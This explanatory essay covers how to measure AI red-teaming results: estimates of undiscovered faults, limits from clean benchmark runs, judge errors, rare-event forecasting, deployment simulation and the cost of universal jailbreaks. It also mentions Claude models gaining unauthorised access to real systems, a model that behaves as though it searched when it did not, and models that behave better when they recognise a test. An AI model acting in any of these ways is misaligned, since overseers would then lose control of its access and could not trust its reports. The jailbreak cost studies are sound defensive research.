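In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on a platform run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. Automation did best on challenges that called for a systematic search, but people who solved some of the more creative ones by hand did so about five times faster. Only 5.2 per cent of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled to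 begin with, so automation may not account for the whole difference. Because the study compares success at set challenges, DeepMind's 2022 experiment is better evidence that people and machines find different faults. In that experiment, the model's questions drew out offensive phrases that were missing from the human-written dataset.

Some failures become visible only after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after replying. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026 they have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This suggests that the company's picture of what attackers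 do was incomplete, though the finding concerns misuse by real customers, not faults that a particular campaign overlooked.

A campaign's results also depend on who decides what counts as a failure. In *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) call for social scientists and computer scientists to work together to study the values and assumptions behind red-teaming, the labour it involves and its psychological effects. Feffer and colleagues similarly ask whose values the tests reflect. One benchmark in their survey measures agreement with Chinese values, while other tests may reflect those of the English-speaking or Western world. If everyone on a team considers a stereotype harmless, nobody will report it, and the model will look better than it would to the people the stereotype insults.

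Feffer and colleagues consider it difficult but possible for companies to include more of the people a system is likely to harm in their red teams. They also cite warnings that "diversity" is usually ill-defined and solves only some problems. A broader team would probably notice more kinds of insult and bad advice, but for biological weapons, a few more specialists would probably help more.

### Estimating how many faults remain

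Two teams that work independently can give a rough idea of how many faults neither has found. Suppose team A finds 40 faults, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A has then found 12 of team B's 30, or 40 per cent. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the faults, team A has found about 40 per cent of those too, so the total is about 100:

N ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then count how many fish in a later catch are marked.

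The calculation assumes that team A's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether team B found it. In practice, some faults are easy for both teams and others are hard for both. Suppose the system has another 100 faults that show up only in a language none of the testers speaks. The teams would still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, and would still estimate 100, but the true total would be 200, with 142 unseen. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when hard faults are merely unlikely to turn up. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. With 20 faults in common instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 60.

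Other problems can push the estimate up. If one team tests images and the other tests text, they will have few faults in common even if together they have found nearly everything. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same fault, since one person might combine two role-play jailbreaks that another would list separately. If stricter matching cut the overlap from 12 to 6 and left the other counts unchanged, the estimate would double to 200.

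Anthropic's search for security incidents illustrates the difficulty of getting two independent looks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first pass to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

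An earlier and a later search that both found the same four cases would give an estimate of four in total, with none unseen. But four is a tiny sample, and Anthropic already knew about these cases when it designed the larger search. AI also did much of the reading both times, so the two searches may have missed the same cases.

A single team can make an estimate from its own records. Suppose it logs 400 successful attacks, sorts them by the fault behind each, and finds 20 faults that appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack will expose a new fault is then about 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it during their wartime codebreaking. In general,

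P(next find is new) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once. To see why it works, imagine removing one attack at random from the log. There is a 20 in 400 chance that its fault appears nowhere else, in which case that attack would have been a new discovery.

The estimated 5 per cent chance of a new find could come from one unseen fault or from thousands of very rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen faults, using f₁, the number seen exactly once, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice. If f₁ is 20 and f₂ is 10, the minimum is f₁² / (2f₂) = 20² / (2 × 10) = 20.

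Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought these methods into software testing, specifically fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Böhme treats each input as a sample from the wild and each new behaviour, such as reaching a previously unused part of the code, as a new species. The Good–Turing estimate then helps testers decide whether to continue, even if they haven't yet found a bug.

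Many fuzzers build on their discoveries by making small changes to inputs that triggered new program behaviour. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the usual estimates of the remaining risk can then be much too low, so testers who rely on them may stop far too early. The estimates assume that the chance of finding a particular bug stays the same, but it rises as the fuzzer learns. Red-teamers and automated attackers like GPT-Red also build on their discoveries, so the same problem probably applies to them.

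None of these formulas accounts for severity, so an unseen jailbreak for ransomware counts the same as one for a rude poem. If the most serious faults are also the hardest to find, a low estimate could be especially misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the similar possibility that some misaligned behaviour that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

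## What a campaign that finds nothing shows

Many campaigns end in a null result, in which the testers do not find the failure they were looking for. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find the failure if it was there. That chance is easy to calculate for a fixed set of prompts, but it has to be measured when testers change their approach as they go, and labs rarely report having measured it.

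### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n prompts at random from some source, and each prompt has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all n get harmless answers is (1 − p)^n.

After a clean result, the testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a result very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means less than 5 per cent, so the highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

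(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a test of n independent trials finds no failures, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that many researchers reuse, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its harm rate on such requests is below about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, so it might still answer one in every 200.

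The red-teamer who got 1,000 refusals to her ransomware requests can't use the rule to claim a rate below 0.3 per cent, because she based each attempt on the last one. Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from the research arm of a security company, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of m, and the answers within a family have correlation ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2 per cent.

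What a campaign shows also depends on what the testers count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. As Kaur points out, readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what a customer experiences.

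The most important limit is that the bound applies only to prompts from the source the testers used. A model that refused every harmful request in English and granted every one in Welsh would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts, and 520 million more like them. In general, if testers draw prompts from a distribution Q and customers draw theirs from P, a clean result limits the average harm under Q, but it places no limit on the harm under P unless the testers have reason to think that P and Q are alike.

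Kaur compared the wording of two popular benchmarks with that of 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real questions. The gap is unsurprising, since few people ask chatbots for help making bombs. A comparison with prompts written by real attackers would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

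### How far a clean result should move a belief

The rule of three gives a limit on p. Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind, by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model's harm rate is p. Under the second it is half that, because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

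Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Someone's odds on the worse hypothesis after the campaign should equal their earlier odds multiplied by Λ, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged.

If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, Λ is about 0.07 for harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Someone who started with even odds should now give the higher rate only a 7 per cent chance of being the true one. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should go from 50 per cent to about 44. At either of these lower rates, a model would probably produce no harmful output in 520 prompts, so the clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

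The risk of false certification is the chance that a model with harm rate p passes the whole test, which is again (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 in 100, this risk falls below 5 per cent at 299 prompts. For p = 1 in 100,000, that takes 299,572 prompts. The table gives these numbers and the larger numbers of prompts that Kaur calculates for moving the odds between p and p/2 by a factor of 10 or 100.

| Harm rate p | Clean prompts for false certification below 5 per cent | To shift the odds tenfold | To shift the odds a hundredfold |
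|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should ask for a hundredfold shift in those odds. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough if an unsafe model would fail on 1 in 100 prompts but far too few if it would fail on 1 in 1,000.

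The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, but the harm rates are assumptions, and so is the ceiling of 100,000 prompts that Kaur treats as the most a lab could feasibly run. With that ceiling, no clean benchmark could even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. OpenAI had already graded samples several times larger than the ceiling by machine, so the ceiling is higher for harms that a machine can recognise. It may be much lower for harms that need a biologist to read every answer.

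Kaur finds that above a certain harm rate, a clean benchmark is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. A tester who runs 520 prompts to compare rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 expects about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. A single failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, and a clean result is somewhat stronger evidence for it. This is correct for an average-case claim, but one harmful answer is still enough to disprove a worst-case claim. Kaur likewise separates how often a model fails from whether it can fail.

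### A whole campaign as one trial

A skilled red-teamer might send 100 messages in an afternoon and get 100 refusals. If she started from a mistaken idea about how the filter works, the messages may all have failed for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. For a second trial, a different person has to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

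Counted this way, Trajectory Labs' 100 hours on Claude Opus 5 were one trial and 10a Labs' 16 hours were another. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula still works. If five independent campaigns of the same kind all find nothing, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent.

That sounds hopeless, but a good campaign can carry far more information than a prompt. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a model that has the fault, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a model whose risk is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

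Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, Λ is one-ninth, and someone who gave the fault a 50 per cent chance should lower that to 10 per cent after a campaign that finds nothing. To get equally strong evidence from a benchmark that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures. Kaur chose the values of q₁ and q₀ to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

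By the same formula, a high attack success rate need not be informative. Suppose a team gets what it counts as a jailbreak from 90 per cent of faulty models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal. Λ is then 0.67, so a failed campaign should lower the chance of a fault only from 50 per cent to 40. If both rates are 90 per cent, Λ is 1, and a failed campaign should not change the estimate at all, because it is equally unlikely with either kind of model. A reader therefore needs to know the team's success rate against acceptable models as well as against faulty ones.

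To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. They could use an older version with a known jailbreak, or weaken one safeguard, and see how often a team that doesn't know about the weakness finds it. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the fault.

Even a good control leaves a lot of uncertainty if few teams try it. If nine out of ten campaigns find the planted fault, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 56 per cent. At that rate, with q₀ at 0.1, a later null result would reduce a 50 per cent chance of a fault to 33 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the true rate were 90 per cent. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and if the real target behaves better because it recognises the test, the control will make the campaign look more sensitive than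 it is. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### What counts as a failure

All these calculations require someone to judge each answer a success or a failure. A strict judge finds more failures than a lenient one in the same answers, so p depends on the judge as well as the model.

The number of tries allowed can affect the success rate as much as the choice of judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own jailbreaking method and 31 per cent for an established rival. The study collected 392 answers to each request for the new method and counted a success if any of them was harmful, but it collected only one answer per request for the rival. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, it has a 98 per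 cent chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. The two success rates measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that the new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked an old Meta model, Llama 2, a set of harmful questions without any jailbreak, taking 50 answers to each at a setting that made its wording very random. For 83 per cent of the questions, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a slightly different judge. Much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may therefore come from asking repeatedly.

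Some of the "harmful" questions were harmless, too, so a model that gave useful answers to them got a bad score. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers thought that only one of ten questions meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities clearly did so.

Errors by an automatic judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that the judge reports is, on average,

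(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

If two systems both give harmful answers half the time, a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each can still score them differently. It might catch 76 per cent of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flag 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but catch 90 per cent and wrongly flag 30 per cent for the second. It would then flag 46 per cent of the first system's answers as harmful and 60 per cent of the second's. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to check their judges separately on each system they compare.

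The success rate that a red-teaming study reports depends partly on the judge used to score the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 studies of red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers applied eight automatic judges from those studies to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, and got success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack, while a human reader found little difference between the two models.

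Some of these disagreements were about what counts as harmful. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as a joke. Other disagreements came from clear mistakes, such as when one judge flagged refusals to explain bomb-making, apparently because they mentioned bombs. One person produced all the human labels, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

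The main worry with a null result is that the judge missed harmful answers. If it catches only a share s of them, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(n × s). One widely used classifier in the comparison missed 21 of the 48 answers that the human reader considered harmful, so s was about 0.56. With that judge, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts would give a limit of about 1 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. The worst judge on this measure missed 35 of the 48, which would raise the limit to about 2 per cent. Both limits assume that the judge misses all kinds of harm equally, but this second judge has no category for misinformation, so it could pass a model that wrote fake news every time it was asked.

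### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers who see no failures can still learn from how close the model came to one. A model that refuses a request may have had a one in a million chance of answering it, or one in a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these chances elicitation probabilities and uses them to predict what will happen when many more people ask.

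"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" starts with perhaps 1,000 requests, estimates each one's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the behavior being tested for), and looks at the ten highest. It reports that the logarithm of the highest probability usually changes by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one in a million chance of working (10^−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance (10^−5). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of five-sixths. It should shrink to about 4.17 at 10,000 requests and 3.47 at 100,000. Testers who have seen only the first 1,000 requests would therefore predict that the riskiest of 100,000 has about a one in 3,000 chance of working.

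The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers but misses instructions that are worded differently.

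The forecasts also give the chance that at least one of many requests succeeds, which is 1 minus the product of every request's chance of failing. This can be high even if no single request is likely to work. So the method supports tail claims, which are about how likely a serious failure is at a given scale. What Jones and colleagues call the "worst-query risk" is the highest elicitation probability among n requests from one source, so it doesn't cover every request that anyone could write. They assume that customers' requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to the model, though they acknowledge that real attackers may.

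Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the failure more common on purpose and then correct the estimate. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries, and a modified version gives it once in ten. In 1,000 samples from the modified version, about 100 will be harmful. Each of them is 100,000 times less likely under the original model, so each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is then 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. The same number of samples from the original model would almost certainly have contained no failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the modified version by adjusting the model's internal activity until it becomes less safe.

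The method fails if the modified version never produces some of the failures that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If the original sometimes gives dangerous answers as computer code and the modified version gives them only as prose, the estimate may be far too low even when the samples contain many failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original model. They pause the model at intervals as it writes and allocate more of their remaining samples to the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

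These methods look for rare answers to a given request. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton looked for rare inputs instead, to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular unlikely word when the inputs came from a stated distribution. They tried importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the word and then corrects for the search. It did better than fitting a curve to the model's internal scores and extrapolating, and both did better than waiting for the word to appear. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero.

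Wu and Hilton hope that such estimates will eventually help with worst-case performance, since an input that is rare in testing may become common later. For the filter with a secret 12-character string, a string drawn at random has a one in 4.7 billion billion chance of being the right one. Proving that the failure rate is lower than that would prove that no string works, which is a worst-case claim. But by the rule of three, even setting a 95 per cent upper limit that low would take about 14 billion billion attempts without a failure. An estimation method could reach that limit in fewer attempts only if it could detect signs of the bypass inside the filter, and a search that missed the bypass would give an estimate of zero.

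For now, these methods support average-case and tail claims about a stated source of inputs. Dorman and Gillman describe the field as "still in its infancy" in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Simulating a release

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the problem of artificial prompts by using real ones. It produced the forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment rule in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (OpenAI, June 2026), checks the method against what happened after earlier releases.

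For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the real figures. They predicted 36.5 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 63.4. Their worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

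The simulation's estimates were more useful when rates changed. Across three releases, a rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where the researchers could compare their simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the usual test in seven. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. They calculate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

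In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a median error of only a factor of 1.2. It got this figure by simulating the older GPT-5.5 on that model's past conversations and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 did. This checks the quality of the simulation, and the error of the GPT-5.6 forecast could be larger. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the procedure too much since then.

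This kind of simulation supports an average-case claim about customers similar to those in the sample. The validation study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through their own software, and anyone who had attached a file. It also could not include jailbreaks that nobody had yet invented. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

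Outsiders can do a rougher version of this. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, but were still accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

The researchers also used about 700,000 real conversation turns to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286 per cent of turns, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower. Theirs is higher because they assume that their automatic audit might miss a problem that appears fewer than ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. The limit still depends on the audit catching every problem that appears ten times or more. The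 main evidence for that is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common fault, before GPT-5.1 came out.

They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### An older result about aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical computer systems had to have a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that this requirement prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which argued that often no one could demonstrate that software met such a requirement, even if it did.

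Testing alone can't support a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, they would need 342 years, and they would have to consider starting again if they changed the software.

A second calculation gives a sense of how little a clean record promises. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is

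(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean conversations, there would therefore be only an even chance that the next million will all be clean, and about a 0.1 per cent chance that the next billion will be. Someone with good reason to think the failure impossible could be far more confident, but that reason would have to come from outside the test, such as from a proof or an understanding of how the system works.

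AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run a million conversations in a day instead of waiting for flight hours to accumulate. But some people deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, and bad weather isn't aimed at a plane's weaknesses in that way.

Strigini and Fenton wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (1996) that a sound demonstration of very high dependability was "still impossible before operation of the software". Popular chatbots now handle billions of queries a day, so a company could collect a large enough sample for such a demonstration soon after release if it could reliably detect failures, but any catastrophe in that sample would already have happened.

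## Hours and dollars needed to break a safeguard

Testers can measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard, but no affordable test can show that it will never break. Makers of safes have long sold their products on the basis of such measurements. A common rating means that skilled testers with ordinary tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of work, so a buyer who expects burglars to have an hour needs a safe with a higher rating.

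For AI, such measurements bear on bounded worst-case claims, which cover only attackers with a stated budget, skill and access. Suppose a team of experts finds a universal jailbreak after six hours. This disproves any claim that people with the team's skill and access can't break the safeguard in six hours, but another team might have succeeded in two. The time and money spent on a successful attack are therefore only an upper limit on the minimum needed. Evidence that attackers must spend at least a certain amount has to come from testers who spent that much and failed, or from an understanding of why the safeguard works.

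Most studies report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of queries, but not the time, money or computing those attacks took. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that this measure ignores differences in the computing attacks need, which can span orders of magnitude. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. That suits automated attacks, while hours are a more natural unit for human experts, and dollars can cover both.

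### From minutes to hours

The longest public series of such measurements comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later model, and the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Safeguards still varied a good deal between models, and the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

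In spring 2026 the institute's red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have measured how much protection the updates added.

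The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, and these also often took only hours. According to OpenAI, some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and seemed to leave its abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

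These results are too few, and measure things that are too different, to show a trend. The 40-fold difference covers certain kinds of request on two models, while the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results are about cyber misuse. A single timing is also a poor estimate of the average. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and succeeds once, after six hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from under two hours to more than 200. The GPT-5.6 result is more reliable because the institute succeeded in round after round.

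Ordinary attackers might need longer than the institute did, since its testers could see the classifiers' verdicts and the monitor's reasoning when they attacked GPT-5.6. But there are many more attackers than institute staff, and the quickest of them matters most. The figures are good evidence that a small expert team with privileged access could break the best-protected models of mid-2026 within a working day or so, but much weaker evidence of how long a talented outsider would take.

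### FAR.AI's price comparison

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, has estimated the dollar cost of breaking several models' safeguards in a single study. In the week of 13 July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They drew the attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations of 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

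The researchers tried each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they started with eight requests per domain and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, applied the same cutoff, and tested those that passed on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the full set in any one domain.

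| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,200 |

Each of the two lower prices is the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one, discounting near-duplicates. This was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The ranking of the models stayed the same. In biology, the random search found no universal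 jailbreak in either of these two weaker models.

These prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but picks combinations of techniques at random. The expert's choices worked far more often. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of them were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones, so someone with this red-teamer's experience would usually succeed on the first or second combination. The expert and the random attacks did best in the same domains, as expected, since both drew on the same 67 techniques. This suggests that the expert mostly found more ways through the same weak points.

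The $14,200 figure is different because no one found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. It comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that work is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that share, an attacker would have to test about 333 combinations on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200. Timm and colleagues describe this as an amount that an attacker "will have to spend" if a jailbreak exists, at 95 per cent confidence. That is too strong, because the figure is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. At a share of 3 in 1,000, someone who spent a tenth of that amount would have about a 9 per cent chance of success. If ten people each spent that much, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would succeed.

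The automatic judge missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks in a sample of 600 verdicts that people checked. If those misses were spread evenly across combinations, a combination would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks found in Grok and Gemini suggest that the misses were less even than that, but some combinations probably still fell just short because of the judge. The judge's miss rate is unknown for well-protected models, where a miss would matter most, because none of the 200 replies sampled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was a real jailbreak.

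The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They looked for specific, relevant and usable-looking detail, so a jailbreak that produced confident but wrong chemistry could have passed. They argue that this would not change the ranking, because the models are so far apart. That seems right, but without a check for correctness, the real danger of a $58 jailbreak is less certain.

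### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

Along with the prices, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered attack of the kinds on FAR.AI's list from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken by methods that other companies already block with publicly described defences, so its developer has no good excuse. Passing doesn't rule out vulnerability to attacks that aren't on the list, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the comparison as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

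The largest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts an attempt in response to how the defence behaves. FAR.AI left them for later versions because they are often more complex and expensive. They have also done the most to undermine past claims of safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

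The original tests found few or no successful attacks, but they were predictably misleading because they mostly used fixed attacks designed before the defence existed. A low success rate for such attacks is good evidence that the defence stops them, but almost no evidence of how much time or money it would take to design a new one. Nasr and colleagues had advantages that criminals may lack, including skill, computing power and detailed knowledge of the defences. The 12 defences were also research proposals rather than a large company's complete set of safeguards, so the 90 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to products like Claude or ChatGPT.

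There is some evidence that products are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". FAR.AI lists this among the techniques it left out.

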